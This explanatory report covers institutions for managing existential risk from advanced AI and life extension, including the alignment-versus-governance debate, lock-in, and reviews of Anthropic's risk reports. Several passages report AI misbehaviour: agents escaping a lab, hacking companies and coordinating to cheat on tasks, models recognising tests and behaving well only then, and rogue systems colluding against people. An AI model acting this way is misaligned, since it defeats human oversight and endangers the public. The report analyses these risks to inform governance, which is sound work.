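# Designing institutions before major technological transitions to manage existential risk

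## Existential risk, technological transitions and institutions

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Humanity probably faced no significant existential risk, apart from the impact of a very large comet or asteroid, until nuclear weapons arrived in the middle of the twentieth century. Many who study the subject expect later technologies, such as engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence, to bring larger risks. Engineers can make each technology safer, but societies also need institutions, such as treaties, regulators, courts and constitutional rules, to settle who may build it, what risks the builders may take with other people's lives, and who can order a halt. Institutions take years to set up, so they must be in place before the arrival of any technology that could soon do permanent harm.

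### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. For example, car theft is a personal, endurable risk, while genocide is a local risk that is terminal for the people it destroys. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

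A decade later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) limited the definition to "premature" extinction, which excludes a species that dies out after achieving what it could. He also described the potential at stake as potential "for desirable future development". The word "desirable" makes the concept partly a value judgement, as Bostrom acknowledges. In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) shortened the definition to "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

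All three wordings cover more than extinction, and Bostrom's also covers more than *Homo sapiens*. He sees no disaster in itself if our descendants change themselves into something else, and he suggests that permanently preventing such change might be an existential catastrophe. A permanent ban on altering human biology could therefore count as an existential risk, which is a difficulty for anyone designing prohibitions.

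Global catastrophic risk is a broader and looser category than existential risk. The publisher's description of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) defines it as a risk with the potential to wreak death and destruction on a global scale, and does not require the damage to be permanent. The 1918 influenza pandemic was a global catastrophe that killed tens of millions of people, but Bostrom points out that it barely shows on a graph of world population over the century. Humanity recovered, so the pandemic was not an existential catastrophe. Bostrom adds that calling a disaster endurable does not mean it is acceptable.

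The U.S. Code (2022) defines "existential risk" only as the potential for human extinction, and "global catastrophic risk" as anything that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. Bostrom and Ord would count a permanent world dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, but under the U.S. definitions it would be a global catastrophic risk at most. Officials follow the wording of their mandates, so the choice of definition affects which risks they look for.

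Nobody knows how large the total existential risk is. Bostrom reported in 2012 that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the question, but he warned that they relied heavily on subjective judgement. His argument about where the risk comes from is firmer. Humanity has survived asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, which is decent evidence that they will not end it in the next hundred, but there is no such record for technologies that do not yet exist.

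### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when a distribution of power, a set of values or an institution becomes very hard to change, perhaps forever. In *The Precipice*, Ord classifies existential catastrophes by the kind of world that would be locked in: one without humans, one without civilisation, or one whose civilisation survives in a terrible form.

An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. Suppose the world's states merge by treaty into one government, and the group in charge then cancels elections and installs surveillance so thorough that no opposition can ever organise. People go on living, perhaps in good health and some comfort. But if the regime never ends, humanity loses every better future it might have had. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists a stable global totalitarian regime among its examples of existential catastrophe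 without extinction.

Dictatorships end when rulers die, armies change sides, or successors stop believing in the founder's ideas. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly what this report calls advanced AI, could remove these causes of change. Software can make exact copies of itself, keep backups in many places, and reload an original version to check whether its goals have drifted. On this argument, a regime that used such systems to enforce its constitution could keep it in force for millions of years. The regime would not need this ability when it took power. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a dictator who secures ten years in office, uses them to find the means to stay for twenty more, and reaches AGI within those twenty.

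*Beyond Existential Risk* rates lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, and rejects the sceptics' reply that the effects of anything short of extinction fade over a long enough history. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill is more cautious. He is not confident that events causing lock-in will happen, but he expects this century to settle about a third of the present uncertainty, measured as variance, about how good the long-run future will be. These judgements concern technology that nobody has yet used to lock in a society, so there is no example to study. The case for taking permanent lock-in seriously depends heavily on what AI will be able to enforce.

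An institution meant to reduce existential risk can also lock in harms that fall well short of catastrophe. In a thought experiment in *Beyond Existential Risk*, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 per cent risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk entirely, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If a surviving future without the government has value V and extinction has value zero, the expected value is 0.99 × V without the government and 0.95 × V with it. The government would therefore eliminate the extinction risk but lower the expected value of the future by 0.04 × V. The numbers are invented, and an extinction risk of 6 per cent would reverse the result, but the example shows that designers have to consider what an institution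 might make permanent as well as what it prevents.

### Institutions and technological transitions

An institution here means a lasting set of rules and the bodies that apply them. Examples include treaties, regulators and term limits. The American statute that defines existential risk created a modest institution by requiring the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk and to report to Congress every ten years.

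Every institution rests on assumptions about the world, and its founders often leave the most basic ones unwritten because no alternative has occurred to anyone. A technological transition is a change in technology large enough to upset those assumptions. Ord describes "great transitions" in human history that accelerated humanity's accumulation of power and shaped everything afterwards. His earliest is the Agricultural Revolution, which began around 10,000 years ago in the Fertile Crescent and independently in several other places. By his account, farming cut the land needed to support one person by a factor of a hundred. The largest foraging communities had perhaps hundreds of members, while some of the first cities had tens of thousands. Settling quarrels by talk and reputation assumes that everyone knows one another. That assumption fails in a city, where people need courts, written records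 and officials to keep them.

Societies had centuries to develop the institutions of earlier technological transitions by trial and error. Some cities and states failed, and others adopted what had worked. A modern transition might allow only decades, or a few years, for this process.

### Why reform after a disaster is not enough

Most safety institutions began with an accident. The *Titanic* sank in 1912 with too few lifeboats for the people on board, and two years later the first international convention on safety at sea required ships to carry enough for everyone. Governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War. Usually, harm occurs, an inquiry finds the cause, and a legislature changes the rules. This process works when the harm leaves people able to investigate and free to change the rules.

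No one could correct the mistakes that led to an existential catastrophe, because extinction leaves no survivors and a locked-in dictatorship leaves people unable to change the rules. Bostrom therefore calls the reactive approach, waiting to see what happens and learning from it, unworkable for existential risk. He adds that attitudes to danger grew out of long, repeated experience with epidemics, wars, earthquakes and industrial accidents, so neither public fear nor existing institutions are likely to be well matched to something that has never happened. In a text for the United Nations Development Programme, which the blog post *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war* reprints, Ord compares the problem to fire, saying that humanity must put out the fires already burning and also create the equivalent of fire brigades and fire-safety codes.

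People can learn from near misses some of what they would otherwise learn from disasters, but only if they hear about them. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships dropped depth charges as warning shots near the Soviet submarine B-59, which was out of radio contact and carried a nuclear torpedo. In Ord's account, the captain thought that war might already have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. The firing rule also required the agreement of the political officer, who held the other half of the key, and he agreed. That would have been enough on any of the other three submarines in the group, but B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. The captain might have drawn back anyway. Still, the rule allowed two exhausted men to start a nuclear exchange, and the public learned of the episode only decades later, too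 late for it to prompt reform at the time.

Even after a disaster that everyone remembers, the political will to pay for defences fades. Ord told Axios in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) that trial and error works only while people still feel the sting of the last error, within a couple of election cycles or sometimes generations.

Incentives make this worse. Safety from existential risk is a global public good, so everyone benefits from it whether or not they help provide it. A country that bears the cost of prevention receives only a small part of the benefit, and most of the people who would gain are not yet born, so they cannot contribute.

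Where trial and error fails, the alternative is to anticipate the danger and get the precautions right the first time. Bostrom doubts that many institutions can do this consistently. He also warns that governments can use speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, so clumsy attempts at precaution could increase existential risk overall. Rules made early may also fit the technology badly.

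### Two transitions still to come

Radical life extension is medicine that slows, stops or reverses ageing enough to lengthen healthy life by many decades or more. No treatment yet does this in people. One that did would do enormous good by preventing a great deal of disease and death. It would also be dangerous, because nearly all political institutions are built on the assumption that office-holders die. Lifetime appointments of judges are made on the expectation that a seat will fall vacant every few decades. Where a dictator has abolished elections and term limits, old age may be the only reliable end to his rule. Fortunes, university chairs and the leadership of parties and churches also change hands partly because people age. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill includes the first immortal beings among the developments that could fix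 the course of the future. Longer life would make such lock-in easier but would not cause it alone, since long-lived rulers could still be removed by a coup or an election, or die in an accident.

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds expert humans across most intellectual work, including research. It undermines the assumption that human labour and judgement are scarce. A government today needs soldiers, police, clerks and taxpayers, who have long limited what rulers can do by being able to refuse. A government that could run its administration and weapons with AI would need far fewer of them. Regulators also depend on this scarcity, because a few hundred specialists can keep up with an industry as long as the industry's own specialists work at human speed. AI may change that too, because it could speed up research, including research on AI itself, until decades of progress happen in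 years or months, which is known as an intelligence explosion. Several jurisdictions already have AI laws and oversight bodies, but most of the institutions that AI would affect are much older and have nothing to do with computers. Advanced AI could also cause extinction directly, if people lost control of it or used it to build weapons. Life extension is a threat mainly through lock-in, and probably a slower one, because even a ruler who does not age would take decades to stay in power beyond a normal lifetime.

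### Technical, ethical and governance work

Three kinds of work bear on risks like these, and a nuclear reactor shows how they differ.

Technical safety work is research and engineering that make the technology itself less likely to cause harm. For a nuclear reactor, this includes building the containment, a thick shell of concrete and steel around the core. Engineers can calculate how much pressure the shell can withstand, test the materials, and estimate how often an accident would release radioactive material despite it.

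An engineering estimate of a nuclear plant's remaining risk does not settle whether that risk is acceptable to the people who live nearby. Answering that question requires an ethical framework, a reasoned account of whose interests count, which risks one party may impose on another, and who may consent to them. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a safety goal that an average person living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1 per cent of the risk of such death from all other accidents. Engineering measurements could not determine that fraction. Setting it required a judgement about what was fair and a decision about who counts as a neighbour, even though fallout can cross borders and the waste will outlast everyone who agreed to the plant.

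A governance framework is the set of rules, powers and procedures that determine who may build or use a technology, and under what conditions. For nuclear reactors, the central part is a licensing body that reviews the design before construction, inspects the plant afterwards and can order a shutdown. Without one, operators are free to ignore good designs and defensible standards. The Chernobyl reactor that exploded in 1986 had no full containment building. Engineers had been putting them around Western reactors for decades, but the Soviet Union had no regulator independent enough to insist on one.

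## What technical safety work can settle and what it leaves open

Designers of institutions for a dangerous technology have to decide early how much of the problem to leave to engineers. If a legislature leaves them too little, it will write rules about matters that only tests can settle. Leaving them too much may produce a technology that works perfectly for its owner, whoever that is.

For advanced AI, one influential view is that nearly everything should be left to engineers, at least for now. This view centres on the engineering problem of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues other goals, perhaps while appearing to cooperate.

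### The case for putting alignment first

The case has two premises:

1. If advanced AI is misaligned, nothing else matters. A system more capable than its makers, with goals that conflict with theirs, would sooner or later take control, and good laws about ownership or taxation would count for nothing afterwards.
2. If advanced AI is aligned, it can solve the other problems. It could design defences against engineered pathogens, find treaty terms that rival states would accept, and advise governments better than any human expert.

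On this view, only alignment needs work before the technology arrives. Supporters add that most other defences only delay the danger. Export controls and laboratory security weaken as knowledge spreads, whereas an aligned superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, might protect humanity permanently. Some also expect AI to do much of the alignment research itself, completing years of work in months, so the research might finish in time even if that looks hopeless at a human pace.

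This is a serious argument. People with limited time can use it to decide what to do first, and it is true that success elsewhere could not make up for a complete failure of alignment.

### Misaligned AI and the decision to build it

Events in 2026 have strengthened the premise about misalignment. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, recounts how AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. By July agents were hacking other companies. Large groups of them coordinated to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources. The incidents are good evidence that capable systems sometimes pursue goals their makers did not choose, but much weaker evidence for the book's thesis that a superhuman system would kill everyone, since nobody has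 built one.

Even if the thesis is correct, institutions still matter. A misaligned system can do harm only if someone builds it, gives it access to important systems and keeps it running after warning signs appear. Company boards and governments make those decisions. Suppose a developer's tests suggest a 5 per cent chance that its next model is dangerously misaligned. As with a nuclear plant, people must still judge whether the risk is acceptable, and a developer who thinks it is can proceed despite the estimate. The harder alignment is, the more depends on institutions, because if it proves too hard to solve in time, the only remaining protection is somebody's power to halt the work.

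The pace of development matters for the same reason. Some researchers who expect very rapid progress doubt that any company could realistically keep the risk low at that speed, although careful work could still reduce it a good deal. Ajeya Cotra noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, had both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. Engineers can recommend such a slowdown, but managers have to order it, and competitors remain free to continue.

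### Whom an aligned system obeys

Even if engineers made an extremely capable AI system that reliably did what its operator wanted, it could still do humanity great damage on behalf of a dictator or a doomsday cult, as the scientist Michael Nielsen points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). He thinks the basic question is how much power a system confers, and that it matters less whether a human operator or the system itself wields that power. People who find an AI takeover implausible often conclude that advanced AI will be safe, which he considers a mistake.

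Nielsen worries mainly about what he calls "recipes for ruin", instructions simple and cheap enough to let a small group with ordinary education and resources do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. He expects science to find some eventually under existing institutions, and superintelligence to make that happen sooner. He has no proof of this, and he says people's intuitions about it vary with their training. Physicists and chemists tend to sense how much destructive potential matter holds, while he suspects most economists do not.

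If "alignment" is used in a wider sense, to mean loyalty to humanity as a whole, then a properly aligned system would refuse the dictator. But somebody would still have to decide what that loyalty requires when people disagree, and whether the system may overrule an elected government that it considers mistaken. An engineer can build a system that follows a given principle, but engineering can't determine which principle to choose. The AI researcher Andrew Critch distinguishes AI safety, which means getting systems to avoid risks, from AI ethics, which concerns the principles that developers and systems should follow. In his view, the word "should" opens a debate in which many groups will try to have their own values accepted. He has also argued that no technical field, including alignment, is certain to help humanity regardless of who applies its results.

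Radical life extension shows the limit of engineering more plainly. A treatment for ageing might pass every clinical trial without side effects and still let a dictator stay in power for two centuries. A drug regulator would be right to approve it. The political danger comes from the treatment working as intended, so better medicine cannot reduce that danger.

People who give priority to technical safety work reply that engineers could align AI to a cautious principle, such as refusing to develop any technology that human institutions cannot keep up with. A superintelligence might well foresee dangerous discoveries, since physicists thought of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone discovered fission. But this approach would protect the world only if no incautious system had similar ability. Advocates of technical work also point out that a rogue AI could cause a catastrophe without exotic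 technology. If ordinary robots and software ran most infrastructure, the systems controlling them could collude to deprive people of food and power. That is a good reason to keep working on control, whatever one thinks about misuse.

The most ambitious answer is that once people can control systems much more competent than themselves, they will no longer face today's political coordination problems, because greater competence solves most problems of that kind. On this view, the dangerous period will last a few decades at most, and institutions built for today's politics will soon be obsolete.

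The case for leaving political problems to aligned AI depends on why those problems persist. Some persist because nobody has found a solution. Two states that would both gain from disarming may fail to agree because neither can check on the other, and an AI might invent a method of inspection that reveals no secrets. Other problems persist because solving them would take power away from somebody. A ruler who does not want elections will not be persuaded by an excellent electoral law drafted by an AI, and he may ask the AI for help with surveillance instead. An aligned system would probably help a great deal with the first kind of problem, but in a conflict of interest it would strengthen whichever side controlled it. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think some problems cannot wait for AI to solve them.

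The order of events also matters, because a person or company will already be giving an aligned superintelligence instructions before it can advise anyone on how to share power. If they intend to keep that control, they may ignore its advice about fair institutions.

### Safety methods and the people who must use them

A safety method protects people only where somebody uses it. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, bases much of his case against giving technical work priority on this fact. Judging by the history of wars and engineering disasters, he thinks it very unlikely that the people who trigger an AI catastrophe will have been following the best safety practices of their time. His main comparison is nuclear technology, whose "alignment" he considers nearly solved because reactors reliably produce energy when their operators want it and warheads would reliably destroy cities. Nuclear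 war remains a danger for institutional reasons.

Casper concludes that AI safety is a never-ending institutional problem. He argues that alignment alone could be enough only if the people controlling AI were reliably benevolent and responsible, and if the combined effects of many systems never caused a catastrophe with no single culprit. He expects powerful AI to spread, as earlier technologies did, and some of its developers to be malicious or reckless. He would therefore prioritize government capacity, transparency, accountability, and disaster preparedness. He also suspects that companies like to describe the danger as technical because the solution then requires them to build ever more powerful systems.

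Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied that almost nobody holds the view Casper was criticizing. He said that practically every alignment researcher he could think of often talks about governance and competitive pressure to cut corners. He thinks humanity avoids extinction either by never building superintelligence, or by both working out adequate safety practices and getting everyone concerned to follow them. He considers all of these very hard. He compares this to research on dangerous viruses, where inventing high-containment laboratories was worthwhile even though some laboratories study potential pandemic pathogens under weak precautions. Some people have to invent the precautions and make them cheap, while others campaign for their use and for an end to the riskiest experiments.

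Casper and Byrnes agreed that alignment solutions should exist but disagreed about how much technical work remains. Casper thought it more likely than not that alignment methods were already good enough for safety. Byrnes strongly disagreed, because he expects future systems to differ from current ones in ways that make alignment much harder. The agents that broke loose in 2026 are evidence against Casper's view, since a leading company with a large safety staff developed them. They don't undermine his point about adoption, which Byrnes's own formula includes.

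Developers can adopt safety methods voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long described his company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a leading developer shows that responsible methods are practical and so raises the standard for the whole industry. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) reprints a long defence of the strategy by Amodei, who says it works far better when the company setting the example is at the frontier. He cites costly decisions, including strong safeguards against biological misuse and support for state legislation. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin had listed contrary decisions, including a revision of Anthropic's safety policy that dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends the revision as necessary flexibility. Even if it was, a rival that had been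 following Anthropic's example could then have dropped the same commitment for the same reason.

A company also needs detailed information to copy a competitor's safety methods. Cotra, who works for the AI evaluation organisation METR, observes that competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share technical information privately, so they learn about each other's methods mainly from published documents. These rarely explain enough for another company to reproduce the method on its own systems.

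A company that has adopted a safeguard may still fail to run it properly. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The rating for part of its chemical and biological risk worsened as a result. Better classifiers would not have prevented the gap, but routine inspection might have caught it sooner.

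Safeguards built into one AI system do not constrain the developer of the next, or anyone who can modify a copy. In 2023 the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues found that a few hundred dollars' worth of additional training made a freely downloadable model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. A developer cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after publishing them.

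Nielsen argues that because companies have commercial reasons to make their products obedient, the market will supply a good deal of alignment work without encouragement, but not measures to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, which no customer pays for. He adds that alignment research hastens dangerous capabilities by making advanced AI easier to sell. He describes the incentives fairly, but probably overstates how much of the right alignment work companies will fund. Customers notice when a chatbot ignores instructions, but they are in no position to notice the kind of misalignment that matters most for existential risk, in which a system behaves well for years but would act against its owners in one rare situation.

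### A model with two routes to catastrophe

Simple arithmetic helps to show what the technical-primacy argument leaves out. Suppose that misalignment has a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Suppose also that if alignment succeeds, there is a 10 per cent chance that people cause one anyway, by misusing AI or by seizing power with it. These figures are illustrative, not estimates. The second danger arises only in the 90 per cent of cases that escape the first, so the total risk is

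0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19, or 19 per cent.

The table gives the total under several improvements.

| Case | Risk from misalignment | Risk from people, if alignment succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Misalignment risk falls by nine-tenths | 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| Both risks fall by half | 5% | 5% | 9.8% |
| Misalignment risk falls by nine-tenths, but only at half of developers | 5.5% | 10% | 15% |

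Cutting misalignment risk tenfold, which would be an extraordinary scientific achievement, leaves slightly more total risk than halving both misalignment risk and the risk from people. Even perfect alignment would leave the 10 per cent risk from people. This result depends on the starting figures. If the risk from people starts at 10 per cent and misalignment risk starts above about 13 per cent, the tenfold reduction becomes the better choice. When misalignment risk starts at 50 per cent, the tenfold reduction brings the total down to 14.5 per cent, compared with about 29 per cent for halving both risks. Someone who thinks misalignment very likely is therefore right to put most effort into technical work, provided that it can achieve such a large reduction.

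The last row of the table adds adoption. If a method removes 90 per cent of the misalignment risk wherever developers use it, and half of them do, it removes 45 per cent of the total, assuming every developer contributes an equal share. In practice, the careful developers may adopt it first. If the half that adopts it accounts for only a fifth of the risk, the method removes just 18 per cent. A cruder method that removes 60 per cent of the risk, used by nine-tenths of equally risky developers, removes 54 per cent of the total. A regulator might therefore sensibly prefer a cheap, less effective method that all developers will use to a more effective one that half of them can refuse.

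The model's biggest omission is any link between the two routes. Alignment makes AI a more dependable tool for everybody, including people who want to seize power. If success in alignment doubled the risk from people to 20 per cent, cutting misalignment risk to 1 per cent would leave a total of 20.8 per cent, which is worse than the starting point. If aligned AI instead helped societies defend themselves and the risk from people fell to 2 per cent, the total would be about 3 per cent. The dispute about whether aligned AI solves the other problems is in effect about how much alignment would raise or lower the risk from people, which nobody has measured.

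The model also treats each danger as a single event. Casper's never-ending problem is better described as a recurring risk, and a risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 39 per cent over fifty years. Building an aligned system once does not remove such a risk unless the system also changes the conditions that renew the risk each year. The model also leaves out catastrophes that no particular actor causes, the relative cost of each improvement, and the people whom delay would deprive of AI's benefits.

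### What governance needs from engineers

Institutions also depend on technical safety work. A law requiring developers to build only aligned systems achieves little if nobody knows how to build or recognise one. Without an accepted test, an inspector could only pass everyone, fail everyone, or defer to the company's own opinion.

The lack of a test is the more serious of the two gaps. In 1970 the US Congress required carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 90 per cent within about five years, which none of them could then do. The deadline slipped, but by 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters. A legislature can sometimes force an invention this way when inspectors can measure the outcome, as they can with exhaust emissions.

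Cotra describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent at best, with no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's goals or only taught it to do well on the benchmark. She thinks companies' current claims are too imprecise to verify, and that the industry will eventually need shared technical standards for every developer, including those abroad. She wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence before they start certifying anything.

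Governments can act before this research is finished. They can already require developers to report incidents, protect employees who raise concerns and secure model weights against theft, because an inspector can check all of these without knowing a system's goals. But compliance with these rules does not show whether a particular model is safe to run.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one attempt to answer that question. Its section on misalignment makes a chain of eight claims. Some concern capability, such as the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Some concern the models' goals, and hold that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others concern safeguards that would limit the damage if the models were misaligned. Among the limitations, Anthropic lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than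 it believes. A model that knows it is being tested may behave well only during the test. The company rated the overall risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

In October METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but the reviewers state that there were no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic has since given some METR staff much closer access.

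The reviewers' best guess was that, as Anthropic claimed, the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

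The reason for the low rating matters more than the rating. If a model is safe because it has the right goals, a more capable successor trained in the same way might also be safe. If it is safe because it cannot yet carry out a catastrophic plan, that protection shrinks each time Anthropic improves its models. Jurkovic and colleagues had limited access and little time, so their rating is an informed opinion, not a measurement. It still undermines any claim that alignment methods have already been shown to work, because those methods were not what kept the risk low at the time of the review.

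METR had reached a similar position in May on a separate danger, that Anthropic's models might automate research and development and so speed up progress beyond anyone's control. METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for the models then in use, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. That evidence included a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion largely because later evidence indicated that the model was incapable of such work. By November the margin of safety looked smaller. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rates the catastrophic risk as low, this time for the models of mid-July, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A regulator who had approved the spring models because they were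 incapable of such research would have needed a new reason to approve the July models.

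## Who may accept the risk, and on whose behalf

Even if we could measure the risk from an AI model exactly, we would still have to decide who may accept it on everyone else's behalf. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Nearly all passengers would refuse. AI companies, unlike the driver, have not asked the people their products may endanger whether they accept the risk.

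The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2 per cent chance that AI development causes human extinction, because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Häggström objects that limiting the risk of each release does not limit the total risk, which would pass 50 per cent after 35 models at 2 per cent each. An institution therefore needs someone to set a limit on cumulative risk.

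The right limit on risk depends on whose interests count and who may consent on their behalf. People who want governments to act on existential risk appeal to the interests of future generations, to what people now alive would pay for safety, or to a duty not to endanger others without their consent.

### The interests of future people

Longtermists hold that improving the distant future is one of the most important moral tasks of our time, and some think it is the most important. They argue that people's well-being matters no matter when they live, that there may be an extremely large number of future people, and that we can sometimes predictably affect their lives. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill put the expected number of future people at 10<sup>14</sup> if humanity stays on Earth, which is more than 10,000 for each person alive today.

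*Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett, 2023) applies this reasoning to laws and public bodies. Its "institutional longtermism" is the view that we should often give significant weight to institutions' expected long-term effects when evaluating them. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that the case may be stronger for institutions than for individuals, but they only sketch their reasons, as a starting point for further research.

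Some of the reasons are empirical. States have far more power than individuals, and the US federal government alone spent about $6 trillion in 2022. A competent, uncorrupt state is useful against pandemics, wars and unforeseen dangers. Institutions also persist. The US Constitution still constrains American politics, and many former colonies still struggle with institutions their colonisers installed. New technology could make institutions last even longer.

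Some objections to longtermism as a personal ethic are weaker when applied to states. Someone who donates to AI safety may have only a tiny chance of making a difference, so the case for donating can require what philosophers call fanaticism, a willingness to pursue tiny probabilities of enormous gains. A fanatic would give up saving a hundred lives for certain for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. States have a much better chance of changing the outcome, and they can organise efforts that would be futile for one person. It also seems too demanding to ask individuals to give up their own projects for strangers in the far future, or to stop favouring their families, but we already expect legislators to be impartial between their relatives and everyone else.

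This comparison favours institutions that already exist and have power. A campaigner trying to found a new treaty body is an individual with a small chance of success, so the problem of tiny probabilities still applies to creating institutions. Taxpayers may also find a longtermist state demanding.

Schmidt and Barrett think the argument is most secure over the next few thousand years. Extending it to millions of years takes more contested assumptions, including that extinction risk will soon fall to a very low level. The philosopher David Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* how much depends on that. In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value *v*, and the risk of extinction in each century is *r*. The expected value of the future is then

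*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*,

which is only 4*v* if *r* is 20 per cent. Halving the risk in this century alone adds just 0.5*v*, because every later century remains as dangerous as before. Now suppose instead that the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every century after it. Halving this century's risk then adds 100*v*, or 200 times as much.

Thorstad considers the evidence for such a fall in risk weak. If he is right, reducing existential risk may still be valuable, but not so valuable that it outweighs everything else a government does. For a longtermist designer, the model also implies that an institution which gets humanity through one dangerous decade is worth far more if something keeps the risk very low afterwards.

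### What people now alive would pay

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. It uses cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Relying mainly on Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the risk of one at 17 per cent or more over a hundred years, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. On these figures, an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in a global catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

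They then consider a programme of prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in a few steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so a reduction of 0.1 points saves at least 181,500 of 330 million American lives in expectation.
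2. The Department of Transportation infers the value of a "statistical life" from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. At its lowest figure, $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
4. About 80 per cent of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

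The benefit exceeds the cost even with these cautious choices, but the assumed 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours. They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. The programme would break even at about 0.06 percentage points, or 0.08 if it counted only the benefit to Americans now alive, but nobody can measure changes that small in the risk of an event that has never happened.

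Their case for the pandemic measures is stronger. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year. The listed measures would cost less than that, and the calculation uses the observed frequency of pandemics.

Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for preferring cost-benefit analysis. A government that believed losing all future generations would be an overwhelming loss should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might raise taxes, cut pensions and build sealed underground colonies, and most voters would soon vote it out. Shulman and Thornley think cost-benefit analysis would provide almost as much protection and keep public support. Longtermists could then try to persuade people to pay a little extra for things that mainly benefit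 future generations, such as refuges.

### Consent to risk

Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses across a population, so it can approve a project that endangers people who never agreed to it. Doctors, by contrast, must get a patient's informed consent even for an operation they expect to help.

Engineers and officials have often taken risks without the consent of the people exposed to them. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project studied whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Their surviving report, dated 1946, found this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The physicists were right, but nobody had asked the rest of humanity whether it accepted the remaining risk.

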